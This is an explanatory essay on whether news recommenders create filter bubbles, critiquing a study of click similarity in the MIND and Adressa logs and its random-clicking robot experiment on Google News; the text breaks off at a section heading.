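# Do news recommenders create filter bubbles? Evidence that readers click on stories like those they have read before

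## What the filter-bubble claim says and what would test it

A news recommender is software that selects and orders news stories for each reader, usually based on the reader's past clicks, other readers' clicks and the text of the stories. The best-known complaint about recommenders, which dates from 2011, is that they enclose each reader in a "filter bubble", a supply of news narrowed to suit what the reader already likes or believes. Researchers still disagree about whether filter bubbles exist. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because the phrase covers several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

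### One turn of the cycle

*Personalized News Recommendation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes the usual sequence. When a reader opens a news site, the system pulls a small set of candidate stories from a much larger pool, ranks them by how well they fit a profile of the reader's interests, and displays the top few, called the slate. It then records what the reader does with those stories and updates the profile for the next visit. Researchers call this a feedback loop because clicks shape the next slate, and the slate limits the next clicks.

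Microsoft publishes a research dataset called MIND, drawn from its news site, with about 160,000 English articles and more than 15 million records, called impressions, from a million users. In the sample record, a reader labeled U131 arrives on the morning of 13 November 2019 with a click history of three stories. The site shows five more, and the reader opens two. At U131's next visit, the click history will hold five stories.

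U131 was shown five stories (exposure) and opened two (consumption). Much of the argument about filter bubbles depends on this distinction. A reader shown only football stories can open nothing else, while a reader shown stories on ten subjects may still open only the football ones. Their clicks look the same, so telling the two cases apart requires a record of what each reader was shown.

Recommenders differ in how they rank the candidates. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, sort them into four kinds:

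- Popularity-based systems rank stories by how many people have clicked them, as in a "most read" box, and need no profile of the reader.
- Collaborative systems recommend what people with similar reading habits have read.
- Content-based systems recommend stories whose text resembles what the reader has opened before.
- Hybrid systems combine several of these signals.

Content-based ranking comes closest to the mechanism that critics fear, and Bastian and colleagues note that it tends to deliver more of the same. Ranking purely by popularity gives everyone the same list, so it cannot put readers in different bubbles.

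News recommenders in use often depend only partly on the individual reader's behaviour. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the hybrid system at Aftenposten, Norway's leading national newspaper. Editors place the first four stories on the front page and three or four others further down. They also choose the pool from which software fills the rest. Each story gets a score from 0 to 100 for popularity, for recency and for how often people who see it click on it. The personalised version adds a score for the individual subscriber, from a collaborative model that the newspaper retrains every three hours on the past 21 days of clicks. Popularity carries 40% of the weight and the other scores 20% each. So a story with 50 on all the general measures ends up with 60 if its personal score is 100, and with 40 if its personal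 score is zero. The personal score can therefore reorder the page, but it will not lift a story to the top if that story does badly on everything else.

POPROX, a newsletter that US academics run as a research platform, relies more on text. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) explain in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building…* that its model converts each headline into a list of numbers, combines the lists for the stories a reader has clicked into one, and scores new stories by how well they match it. From reading the output, they suspect that using one list per reader favours some topics over others and works badly for people with several unrelated interests. If so, a recommender could unintentionally narrow a reader's news because it represents their interests too coarsely.

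### Where the worry comes from

The idea of a newspaper for one person is older than news recommenders. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined a computer agent that would read every newswire and newspaper and compile a personal summary, "printed in an edition of one". He called it the Daily Me.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, saw the same prospect as a danger. In 2001 he popularised the term "echo chamber" for online life, and he later wrote of "information cocoons", in which "we hear only what we choose". In *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (2016), Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues identify two fears in his work. One is that people who never encounter opposing opinions will drift towards more extreme ones. The other is that a society whose members share few experiences will lose some of its cohesion. In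 Sunstein's account, people create these cocoons mainly through their own choices.

Eli Pariser, an activist, shifted the blame to the software in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He wrote that personalisation creates "a unique universe of information for each of us". He described a "you loop", in which a click signals an interest, the system responds with more on that topic, and the extra stories strengthen the interest. Dahlgren (2021) objects in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure* that Pariser built the case mainly on anecdotes, such as two people who searched Google for "BP" and got different results, and extended it to the whole political process.

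### Filter bubble, echo chamber, selective exposure

The terms are most useful when they are distinguished by who does the selecting. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person is shown, caused by personalised selection. Selective exposure is a person's own tendency to choose agreeable or familiar content. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views they already hold and rarely meet rebuttals, whatever the cause. Somebody who reads only left-wing blogs and listens only to left-wing radio may be in an echo chamber with no algorithm involved. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues draw the same line between "self-selected" personalisation, as when an opponent of immigration skips stories about its economic benefits, and "pre-selected" personalisation, as when a news site infers that person's politics and stops displaying such stories.

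The literature uses these terms much more loosely than this. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, use "echo chamber" for both Sunstein's idea and Pariser's. Wang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, prefer "information cocoon" as the broad term, and apply "filter bubble" to individuals and "echo chamber" to groups. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, compare five published definitions of "filter bubble". One is a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. Another is a group of people who choose to talk mostly to each other and exclude outsiders. Of these two definitions, a reader whose app recommends more cookery stories every week fits only the first, and a closed circle of friends who swap political articles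 by email fits only the second.

Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, coded 40 empirical studies and found that researchers had used the term "filter bubble" while measuring three different things: what the system recommends, what people do with the recommendations, and what people come to prefer. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found that results depend on method. Studies of people's tendency to connect with others like themselves, and studies that mine social media data, often support the echo-chamber hypothesis, while surveys and studies of people's wider media diet tend to challenge it. Counting the papers for and against is therefore a poor way to settle the question. So is relying on a one-line verdict, such as Axel Bruns's in *Filter bubble* (2019) that there is "scant empirical evidence" for the phenomenon.

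### Four claims to test separately

Stray and colleagues suggest dropping the metaphors and measuring what people engage with, what they are shown, what they think, and how each of these affects the others. For news recommenders, this approach divides the filter-bubble worry into four claims: readers prefer stories like those they have read before, the recommender offers more of these stories than editors would, the range of stories it offers narrows as the cycle repeats, and this narrowing changes readers' opinions.

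**Readers prefer familiar stories.** Testing this requires a record of what readers passed over as well as what they opened, which logs like MIND provide. *Temporal and Content Coupling Analysis of Social Media User Behavior* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that on Microsoft's site, the stories readers clicked resembled their earlier clicks more than the stories they ignored did. Click histories also help to predict clicks. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), a language model trained on MIND was asked to pick the clicked headline from a list of up to five, and its score improved by 9.3 points when it saw the reader's last ten clicked headlines.

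But the recommender had already chosen every story in that log, so a click there reflects both the story's appeal and the decision to display it. People also tend to click whatever is at the top of a page (position bias). The cleanest remedy is to insert items at random and see what people choose. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* includes such a comparison for videos that a platform placed at random in its feed. There, viewing history improved a general-purpose model's guesses by 5.85 points, compared with 9.35 on MIND, while the smaller model trained on clicks gained almost nothing. These results fit the idea that the recommender inflates the apparent taste for the familiar, but videos and news differ too much for the comparison to settle it.

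Readers may also click on things they don't like. Dahlgren gives the example of an atheist who visits a religious website to find arguments to rebut. And people who prefer information that supports their views don't necessarily avoid information that challenges them. Dahlgren cites a 2009 meta-analysis in which people favoured supporting over challenging information by 0.36 standard deviations, a modest effect, and notes that the evidence for active avoidance is much weaker.

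**The recommender offers more of the familiar than editors would.** Testing this claim requires comparing what readers see with what similar readers would have seen on the same day without personalisation, ideally by assigning readers at random. Holzleitner and colleagues did this for 34 days with about 58,000 Aftenposten subscribers, and the personalised half saw and read a more diverse mix of articles than the rest. This is an imperfect test of the critics' claim because the other half got a page that software had ranked mostly by popularity and recency, from a pool the editors had chosen, and the analysis left out stories that editors had placed by hand. The result shows that light personalisation can produce more variety than a popularity ranking, but not how it would compare with an editor who arranged the whole page.

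**The range of stories offered narrows as the cycle repeats.** A single slate cannot show this, even if it is lopsided. Researchers have to follow the same readers' slates over weeks or months, and they need a comparison group because the news itself changes. In the last week of an election campaign, for example, everybody's slate fills up with politics. Wang and colleagues found that variety fell over successive rounds of recommendation for most of the models they tested, but they used simulated clicks. In real use, the narrowing may also weaken. Stray and colleagues point out that a system may have a built-in diversity rule, and that people have limited time and hear things from friends and family. So it matters whether variety keeps falling or levels off, and at what point.

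**The narrowing changes readers' opinions.** Most of the public alarm is about this claim, and it is the hardest to test. Researchers must measure opinions separately from clicks, typically with surveys before and after, and randomly vary what people see. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the news changed readers' opinions or readers chose news that fit the opinions they already had. Dahlgren considers the claim that narrower feeds make society more polarised unsubstantiated. Stray and colleagues think each causal link in the loop probably exists in some form, but that the effects may be small and depend on context. They add that nobody can yet link the results together, because each study measured something different.

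Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and which ones are true affects what, if anything, should be done. If readers prefer familiar stories and the recommender doesn't strengthen that preference, the problem is selective exposure, and switching the recommender off would not help. If the recommended stories become less varied but readers' opinions don't change, readers may be getting duller news, which is a much smaller worry than harm to democracy.

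### Measuring similarity and variety

To test this at scale, researchers need to measure how similar two stories are. They usually start with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Tan and colleagues make theirs from story titles with BERT, a widely used model whose standard version produces 768 numbers per text.

Two numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose one measures how much a headline is about sport and the other how much it is about money. "Football club sold to investors" might get (3, 4) and "Football club signs record-priced striker" (4, 3). Cosine similarity scores how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

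cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products to get 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each list has length 5, the square root of 9 + 16, so the denominator is 5 × 5 = 25 and the similarity is 0.96. A score of 1 would mean the two lists point in exactly the same direction. "Cyclist wins mountain stage", at (5, 0), scores 15/25, or 0.6, against the story about the investors. In a real embedding, no single number has such a clear meaning, but the arithmetic is the same.

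A high similarity score means that two texts are about similar things, not that they agree. An embedding may well place "Tax cut will help families" and "Tax cut will hurt families" close together, because they share a subject and nearly all their words.

The common measure of variety across a whole slate is entropy, which shows how evenly stories are spread over categories such as sport, politics and health. If p is the share of stories in a category, entropy is the sum over all categories of −p × log₂ p, measured in bits. Ten stories split evenly over two categories have an entropy of 1 bit, and ten stories in ten different categories have 3.32 bits. Nine sports stories and one on politics also cover two categories but have an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Some researchers use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 instead of 1 and 2.30 instead of 3.32, so figures from different papers are not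 always comparable.

Entropy also depends on which categories are used. MIND has 20 broad categories and 257 subcategories, and a slate of ten politics stories has zero entropy across the broad categories even if the stories cover ten countries from ten points of view. A slate with the highest possible entropy can still closely resemble the click history of a reader who has always read stories in every category.

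## Microsoft News and Adresseavisen: clicked stories compared with stories shown but not clicked

In April 2026, Tan and colleagues applied these measures to two public logs and reported that people on Microsoft News open stories resembling their past reading. They are probably right about the direction of the effect, since click histories have also been found to help a language model predict the next click. But they don't report the size of the effect, and their way of combining data from different readers could produce part of the gap between clicked and unclicked stories even if nobody preferred familiar ones.

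### The two logs

Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2020) introduced the first log in the paper *MIND*. They picked its users at random from those with at least five clicks on Microsoft News between 12 October and 22 November 2019. The site gathers articles from many publishers.

The second log, Adressa, comes from Adresseavisen, a local newspaper in Trondheim. The newspaper and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) released it together.

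| | MIND | Adressa |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Microsoft News, an aggregator | Adresseavisen, a single newspaper |
| Language | English | Norwegian |
| Period | 12 October to 22 November 2019 | ten weeks, January to March 2017 |
| Users | 1,000,000 | 3,083,438 |
| Stories | 161,013 | 48,486 |
| Clicks | 24,155,470 | 27,223,576 |
| Lists stories the user saw but ignored | yes | no |

The last row matters most here, though Adressa is otherwise the richer log. Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024), who introduced a third dataset in *EB-NeRD*, note that Adressa includes reading time, location, device and subscription status, and that it covers clicks from article pages as well as the front page. MIND covers only the front page, so a reader's history in MIND can lack stories reached through links in other articles. Tan and colleagues use MIND mainly to study what people choose, and Adressa mainly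 to study when they read.

Wu and colleagues don't explain how Microsoft's system chose the stories in each MIND slate, as Vrijenhoek (2023) points out in *Do you MIND?*, which assesses the dataset for research on news diversity. Slates also vary a great deal in length. In the one-day part of the log that Vrijenhoek analysed, the average slate had 37 stories, but a quarter had ten or fewer. Microsoft shuffled the order of the stories in each slate before releasing the data, so researchers cannot correct for position bias.

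Tan and colleagues kept only users with more than ten interactions, to have enough data on each, but they don't define an interaction. *Why Do We Click* (Xun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which added images to MIND, reports a median click history of ten stories, an average of 17 and a maximum of 801. If an interaction means a click, the rule would therefore exclude about half of all readers. The result describes fairly regular readers, whose clicks may also be the easiest to predict, since Wu and colleagues found that recommenders generally did better on users with longer histories.

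Tan and colleagues also had to update each reader's history, adding every new click before scoring the next slate. Microsoft's histories for the fifth week of the log, for example, cover only the first four weeks, so they leave out anything the reader opened earlier in the fifth.

### From headlines to two scores

Microsoft's documentation includes a sample record that shows how the method works. A reader labelled U397059 visited at 10:22 on the morning of 15 November 2019 with six stories in the click history. The site showed seven stories, and the reader opened two. For this visit, the steps are:

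1. Use BERT to make an embedding of each of the thirteen titles.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each of the seven stories on the page and each of the six past clicks. This gives 42 scores, six for every story on the page.
3. Reduce each story's six scores to two numbers, the maximum and the median.
4. Put the two stories that the reader opened into one group and the other five into a second group.

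Tan and colleagues do this for every impression, then compare the clicked stories with those shown but not clicked. If readers prefer stories like those they have read before, high scores should be more common among the clicked stories.

The maximum and the median measure different kinds of familiarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one story scores 0.95, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40 against the reader's six past clicks. Its maximum is 0.95 and its median is 0.50, because it closely matches one story the reader has opened and is much less similar to the rest. A second story scores 0.70, 0.70, 0.65, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.60. Its maximum is lower, at 0.70, but its median is higher, at 0.65, because it is moderately similar to all six.

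A high maximum often has an innocent explanation. One article in MIND, headlined "Mike Tomlin: Steelers 'accept responsibility' for role in brawl with Browns", covers an American football coach's response to a fight the week before. Somebody who had read about the fight and then opened this story would have a very high maximum, but they would be following a news event as it developed, which newspapers have long encouraged.

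The median has the opposite weakness. It works well for a reader with one main interest but badly for a reader with several. If a reader's history consists of two football stories, two recipes and two political stories, a new recipe matches only two of the six. The median reflects the four mismatches, so the score will be low even if the reader loves recipes.

### The right-shift

Tan and colleagues plot each story by its two scores, the maximum and the median, and subtract the distribution of unclicked stories from that of clicked ones. Clicked stories are more concentrated where both scores are high. The researchers conclude that people tend to choose stories similar to their past reading, and that the choice depends more on a story's overall match with their reading history than on its match with a single past story.

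The first conclusion follows from the plot, at least as a description of what people clicked. The second is harder to support because Tan and colleagues don't report how well each score alone separates clicked from unclicked stories, which is the comparison needed to rank the scores. Microsoft's system had also chosen every story in the log, so the researchers ran a separate experiment with robots that clicked at random.

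The paper shows the right-shift only in plots. It describes the difference as significant, but gives no average for either group, no gap between the averages and no statistical test. The closest it comes to an effect size is a set of curves that plot the Wasserstein distance against the variety of the slate, with no values given in the text. This distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another. It is never negative, so it cannot show which group scored higher.

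The missing number matters because MIND contains millions of impressions, so even a gap far too small for any reader to notice would pass a significance test. If a clicked story outscored an unclicked one 52% of the time, familiarity would barely affect what people read, whereas at 80% it would dominate. The published plots show the direction of the difference, but readers have to guess how much it matters.

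Tan and colleagues also checked two readers picked at random from MIND. For both, the clicked stories generally scored higher than the unclicked ones, although the scores differed between the two readers. This is a useful check that the pattern can appear within one person's reading and doesn't come only from mixing different people together. But it is very weak evidence of how common the pattern is, because even if only half of all readers showed it, two picked at random would both do so a quarter of the time. The share of readers who show the pattern would be more informative, and the log contains enough data to calculate it.

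Tan and colleagues call their result the "right-skewed phenomenon", which is misleading, and "right-shift" would be clearer. In statistics, a right-skewed distribution has a long tail of high values. *What Drives Readership?* (2021), a study of news recommendations, uses the term this way for the popularity of articles, because most get few clicks and a handful get a great many. Tan and colleagues instead mean that the scores of clicked stories lie further towards the high end than those of unclicked stories. This can be true whatever the shape of either distribution. Scores crowded near the top of the scale, with a few much lower, would be left-skewed.

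### How pooling can create a gap

Tan and colleagues put all the clicked stories into one group and all the unclicked stories into another, regardless of slate. Long slates then supply most of the unclicked stories, which can produce a gap between the groups even if readers don't prefer stories like those they have read before.

Take an invented case with two slates. The first has two stories, both with a similarity of 0.8 to the reader's history. The second has ten stories, all with a similarity of 0.4. Each reader opens one story. Neither can be choosing the more familiar story, since all the stories in a slate are equally familiar. But the pooled averages differ:

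- clicked stories: (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.60
- unclicked stories: (1 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.44

The gap of 0.16 comes entirely from the lengths of the slates, which can also reverse it. If the short slate scores 0.4 and the long one 0.8, the clicked stories still average 0.60 but the unclicked ones average 0.76, and readers seem to avoid stories like those they have read before. Pooling can therefore hide a real preference as easily as it can create a false one.

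Comparing stories only with others in the same slate solves this problem. One method is to subtract the average score of each slate's unclicked stories from the average score of its clicked stories, then average these differences over all slates. In the example, the first slate gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and the second gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the gap disappears. Another method is to pair each clicked story with each unclicked story from the same slate and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the clicked one scores higher. A result of 50% means no preference. Developers of news recommenders already use such a measure, called AUC, to judge how well a system ranks stories.

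The published plots don't show how much pooling affected the right-shift. That depends on whether short slates on Microsoft News contained more familiar stories than long ones, which Tan and colleagues don't report. They knew slate length could interfere, because they limited a later analysis of slate variety to slates of 10 to 15 stories, but they mention no such limit for the main comparison.

### Longer histories raise the maximum

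The maximum, however, tends to rise as the history grows, because a new story is more likely to resemble one of the past titles by chance when there are more of them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each past title has a 2% chance of scoring above some high threshold against a new story, independently of the other titles. The chance that at least one of n past titles does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after 10 clicks and 87% after 100. After 100 clicks, most new stories look closely related to something in the history, even though the reader's tastes haven't changed.

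This does not bias comparisons within one slate, because all the stories in a slate face the same history. It does bias them when researchers pool readers who click at different rates. For example, suppose two people each see 20 stories and open some of them at random. The first has 10 past clicks and opens one story, and the second has 100 past clicks and opens four. Of the five clicked stories, the expected share above the threshold is (1 × 18% + 4 × 87%) / 5, or about 73%. Of the 35 unclicked stories, it is (19 × 18% + 16 × 87%) / 35, or about 50%. A large right-shift appears even though both people choose at random, because the heavier reader supplies most of the clicks.

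The maximum rises with history length, and histories in MIND run from a handful of stories to 801, a range wide enough for this to matter. The median doesn't rise with length in the same way, so a right-shift in the median is better evidence than one in the maximum. Pooling slates can still distort the median, though.

### Personal taste and everybody's taste

A clicked story may resemble a person's past reading because most people like the same things. If celebrity stories attract nearly everyone, they will fill most click histories and get most of today's clicks. Clicked stories will then be more similar to past reading than unclicked stories in the same slate, even if all readers have identical tastes.

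One could check this by scoring each slate against the history of a different reader, picked at random from people with equally long histories. Most of the gap would come from shared tastes if it stayed almost as large, whereas a large drop would mean the match was personal. Tan and colleagues don't report this test.

Shared tastes may explain a good deal. Cho, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Overlooked Significance of Underutilized Contextual Features*, compared deep-learning recommenders, which match the text of a story to the reader's history, with simple models built on general features such as popularity, click rate and freshness. The simple models performed much better. Kruse and colleagues found something similar at Ekstra Bladet, a Danish newspaper. On AUC, where random guessing scores 50, a well-known recommender that relies on click histories scored 61.0, only slightly more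 than the 59.7 for a list of the most-clicked articles.

The category counts in MIND are also a reason not to assume that readers simply repeat themselves, since the mix of clicks on 15 November 2019 was quite different from the mix in readers' histories. By Vrijenhoek's count for that day, sport made up 14% of the stories in the histories, 16% of the stories on offer and 25% of those clicked. Finance made up 7% of the histories, 7% of the stories on offer and 3% of clicks. These are averages over all readers, so each reader could still have favoured stories like those they had read before, with football fans choosing football and cooks choosing recipes.

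### What Adressa can and cannot add

Tan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Adressa, which does not record the stories that readers ignored. They used a "proxy exposure" instead, treating each user's last click as if it were a story in a list shown to the user and computing its similarity to the user's earlier clicks. The scores clustered at the high end, as they did for clicked stories in MIND, and the researchers take this as support for the pattern.

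Adressa includes only clicked stories, so it cannot show a right-shift, which is a difference in scores between clicked and ignored stories. High scores for clicked stories alone mean little. Adresseavisen is a local newspaper, so many of its headlines presumably concern the same places and institutions, and a reader who clicked at random might get high scores too. Using each reader's last click makes the problem slightly worse, because the reader's history is longest at that point and a maximum taken over more stories tends to be higher.

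When a dataset doesn't record which stories people saw, Cho and colleagues follow earlier work and substitute stories that other users clicked in the preceding ten minutes. This method would give Tan and colleagues an imperfect second group for comparison. There is no evidence that the reader saw those stories, and since somebody had just clicked on each of them, they are more popular than the average story on the page.

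### What a headline score measures

All the similarity scores in the study come from titles. In MIND, a title averages 11.5 words and an article body 585. Ignoring the body is defensible because readers haven't seen it when they decide whether to click. Xun and colleagues make this argument, but add that readers do see the picture and the category label. When they gave a recommender this visual information, its AUC rose from 67.6 to 68.7, so the picture and layout contain some information about clicks that a title-only score misses.

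Titles also hold most of the useful information in the text. Wu and colleagues' recommender had an AUC of 66.2 when trained on titles alone, 66.3 on bodies alone, and 67.4 on titles, abstracts and bodies together. Title-only scoring will sometimes misjudge a story, especially when the headline is vague or omits the subject to attract clicks, but it probably isn't the study's main weakness.

BERT's similarity scores are a bigger worry. According to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), BERT's embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so even random words have an average cosine similarity well above zero. If the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, that average would be about zero. The amount varies between versions of the model. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025), the average similarity between the word embeddings at BERT's input is 0.44 for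 a standard version that ignores capital letters and 0.14 for the equivalent version that keeps them. These figures are for single words and don't carry over directly to whole titles, but they show why a similarity of, say, 0.6 has no fixed meaning. Tan and colleagues don't name the version they used.

Crowding also makes the scores less accurate. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 models on sentence pairs whose similarity people had already judged or labelled. Cosine similarity had an average correlation with the human answers of 0.60 on models whose embeddings spread out evenly, but 0.32 on crowded models, which include the basic English BERT. Removing the ten directions that dominated the crowded embeddings raised the correlation to 0.42. Multilingual BERT's embeddings, a natural choice for Norwegian headlines, were well spread.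 So if Tan and colleagues used different versions of BERT for the two logs, the scores from Adressa and MIND are not on the same scale.

Crowded embeddings alone wouldn't shift clicked stories toward higher similarity scores, since the same model scores clicked and unclicked titles. Random errors would mostly blur a real difference, so the true preference could be stronger than the plots suggest. But title length might differ between the two groups, and that could produce a shift. Mitra and Kumar (2026) show in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* that when embeddings are crowded, longer texts get higher scores whatever they are about.

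Their explanation starts with how a model turns a text into one embedding. A common method is to average the embeddings of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a crowded model, each token's embedding consists of a large part that all tokens share and a smaller part specific to the token. Averaging leaves the shared part alone, while the specific parts partly cancel out, and they cancel more when there are more tokens. Long texts therefore end up closer to the shared direction, and closer to each other. For two unrelated texts with m and n tokens, the expected similarity is roughly

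1 / √((1 + ρ/m) × (1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the size of the specific part relative to the shared part, both squared. Take an invented value of ρ = 4 and a past title of 12 tokens. An unrelated new title of 6 tokens would score 0.67 against it, and an unrelated new title of 12 tokens would score 0.75.

If Microsoft News readers are more likely to open stories with longer headlines, this alone would push the clicked group to the right. The log could show whether they are. The problem also depends on how Tan and colleagues got from tokens to titles, which they don't describe. Comparing within a slate wouldn't help, because headlines in the same slate differ in length. A researcher would have to compare headlines of similar length or switch to a model trained to score similarity between sentences. Most models of that kind in Parupudi's test were not crowded.

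### Differences between groups of readers

Tan and colleagues also asked whether some people stick to familiar stories more than others. They took the three news categories that each user clicked most, which together cover more than 90% of clicks, and used the K-means algorithm to group users with similar interests. K-means had a silhouette score of 0.63, higher than three alternatives. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the clusters are more distinct.

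On Adressa this produced four groups. "Timeliness" readers mostly click general news, "entertainment" readers mostly click sport, "in-depth" readers favour paid content, and "diverse-interest" readers spread their clicks widely. MIND has a group centred on lifestyle topics instead of the in-depth group.

In Adressa, clicked stories were most similar to reading histories among entertainment and timeliness readers. They were less similar among in-depth and diverse-interest readers, and the researchers conclude that past interests influence these readers less. In MIND, entertainment and timeliness readers also clicked stories more similar to their histories than diverse-interest readers did. For MIND, Tan and colleagues also plot the distance between clicked and unclicked stories within each group, and report that diverse-interest readers respond more to how varied the stories shown are. As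 with the main result, they give plots without effect sizes.

Much of the contrast between groups follows from how the researchers defined them. Suppose that two titles in the same category have a similarity of 0.7 and two titles in different categories 0.4. One reader has ten past clicks, all on sport. Another has four on sport, three on politics and three on food. Both now open the same sports story. For the first reader, the story has a similarity of 0.7 to all ten past clicks, so the median is 0.7. For the second, it has a similarity of 0.4 to six of the ten, so the median is 0.4. The maximum is 0.7 for both, but the median makes the second reader seem far less attached to past interests. A group of people with varied histories will nearly always have a lower median, even if each of them is devoted to all of their interests.

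A fair test compares the stories that members of a group clicked with the stories they were shown but didn't click. Adressa doesn't allow this comparison, and MIND has no in-depth group, so that group can't be tested. Its scores are probably low because paid content can be about any topic, so people who read a lot of it tend to have mixed reading histories.

The groups also differ in how much they read. On Adressa, timeliness and entertainment readers click more often than diverse-interest readers, so they have longer histories and therefore a higher maximum by chance. On MIND, diverse-interest readers click more often, so the same effect would raise their maximum instead.

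Tan and colleagues also compared people who read mainly in the daytime with people who read mainly at night, and found no significant difference in how closely their clicks matched their reading histories.

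## Random-clicking robots on Google News: is the reader or the recommender the cause?

On Microsoft News, the stories readers clicked resembled their past reading more than the stories they ignored did. This right-shift could come from readers' tastes or from the way Microsoft's recommender chose and arranged the stories. To find out which, Tan and colleagues ran robots that clicked at random on Google News. The robots' clicks showed no right-shift, and the researchers concluded that readers cause it. That doesn't follow, because random clicks show no right-shift on any site, even one where the recommender causes all of the right-shift in readers' clicks.

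### The experiment

The robots used 36 newly registered accounts with no browsing history to visit the "For You" page, where Google News lists stories picked for each user. Each robot loaded 50 stories at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. from 1 to 30 September 2023. Each time, it opened ten of them at random and imitated the time a person would spend reading.

This produced 181,694 records, an average of 5,047 per account. If each record is one loaded story, a complete schedule would have produced 6,000 per account (30 days × 4 sessions × 50 stories), so about 16% are missing. The researchers don't explain why. The losses were fairly even across accounts, which each had between 4,709 and 5,144 records.

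Tan and colleagues built each robot's click history from everything it had opened in earlier sessions, as they had for MIND. They analysed the last 50 "exposure units" of each account. If a unit is a session, as it is elsewhere in the paper, this covers about the second half of the month, when each robot had a history of roughly 500 to 1,000 clicks, compared with ten for the median reader in MIND.

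They then plotted how similar each clicked and unclicked story was to the robot's history. The randomly clicked stories were no more similar to it than the unclicked ones. They say this "directly supports" the conclusion that the right-shift comes from people's own interests and not from the recommender.

### Why random clicks could not show a gap

Suppose a slate has n stories and a robot opens k of them at random. Each story has a k/n chance of being clicked, however similar it is to the robot's history. The clicked and unclicked stories therefore have the same expected average similarity, which is the average for the whole slate. The recommender determines how similar the stories in the slate are to the history, but not which of them the robot clicks.

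For example, imagine a recommender that has noticed a few football clicks and now fills 40 of the 50 places with football stories, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the history. The other ten stories score 0.2. A robot that opens ten stories will on average open eight about football and two others:

- clicked stories: (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.76
- unclicked stories: (32 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.2) / 40 = 0.76

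A second recommender might offer five football stories and 45 others. Both averages would drop to 0.27, again with no gap. The robot experiment gives the same result for both recommenders, although only the first is a textbook filter bubble.

The robots do provide a useful check on the researchers' software, because rebuilding a history after every click is easy to get wrong. If the program had added a story to the history before scoring it, each clicked story would have been compared with itself, and the resulting similarity of 1 would have created a large false gap. That gap would also have appeared in the robots' data, but it did not.

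The check doesn't test for distortions that depend on differences between slates or between people. Every robot slate was meant to have 50 stories and ten clicks, so mixing short and long slates could not create a gap, as it might in MIND. All the robots clicked at the same rate, and none preferred longer headlines.

The comparison does show that people on Microsoft News don't click at random. One possible reason is that they prefer familiar stories, but people also click on stories at the top of the page, popular stories, and well-written headlines. Random clicking removes all these influences at once, so the experiment can't show which of them matter.

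### Prominence on the page

Researchers usually describe position bias with the "examination hypothesis", under which a reader clicks a story only if they notice it and find it relevant. The bias at position k is the probability that the reader notices a story there. According to *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024), a common model makes this probability proportional to k^−β, where β sets how quickly it falls with position. With β = 1, a reader is half as likely to notice the second story as the first, and a fifth as likely to notice the fifth.

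The order in which a recommender lists stories can make clicked stories more similar to a reader's history than unclicked ones, even if the reader has no preference for the familiar. Suppose a recommender lists five stories whose similarities to the reader's history are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, in that order. The reader finds them equally interesting and opens one, but attention fades down the list, so the chance of opening the k-th story is proportional to 1/k. On average, the clicked story has a similarity of 0.68 and the unclicked stories 0.58. If the recommender reversed the order, the clicked story would average 0.52 and the others 0.62, and the same reader would seem to avoid familiar stories.

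Microsoft News has a strong position bias. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DebiasRec*, studied logs from the site for 13 October to 13 November 2019, nearly the same weeks as MIND. The click rate fell rapidly further down the page and was higher for stories displayed at a larger size. Their recommender, which took position and size into account, had an AUC of 63.7, compared with 62.8 for the best model that ignored both.

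They had to assemble their own dataset because no existing news dataset recorded position and size. Microsoft shuffled the slates in MIND, so a researcher who works only from that log can't tell whether the familiar stories were also the prominent ones. They may well have been, since a personalised ranking is meant to put stories that match a reader's interests near the top. If they were, position bias explains at least part of the right-shift.

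The unclicked stories pose a related problem, because a reader who never scrolled down to a story did not reject it. *What Drives Readership?*, the study at the Austrian newspaper Die Presse, found that over two weeks in 2020, readers on computers scrolled far enough to see their recommendations 26.9% of the time, and readers on phones 17.6% of the time. Phone readers who did see them were more likely to click, at 13.4% against 10.5% for computer readers. Microsoft's documentation describes the unclicked stories in MIND as "displayed", but doesn't say whether that includes stories the reader never scrolled to. If it does, the unclicked group mixes stories that readers turned down with stories they never saw.

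### Stories that everyone opens

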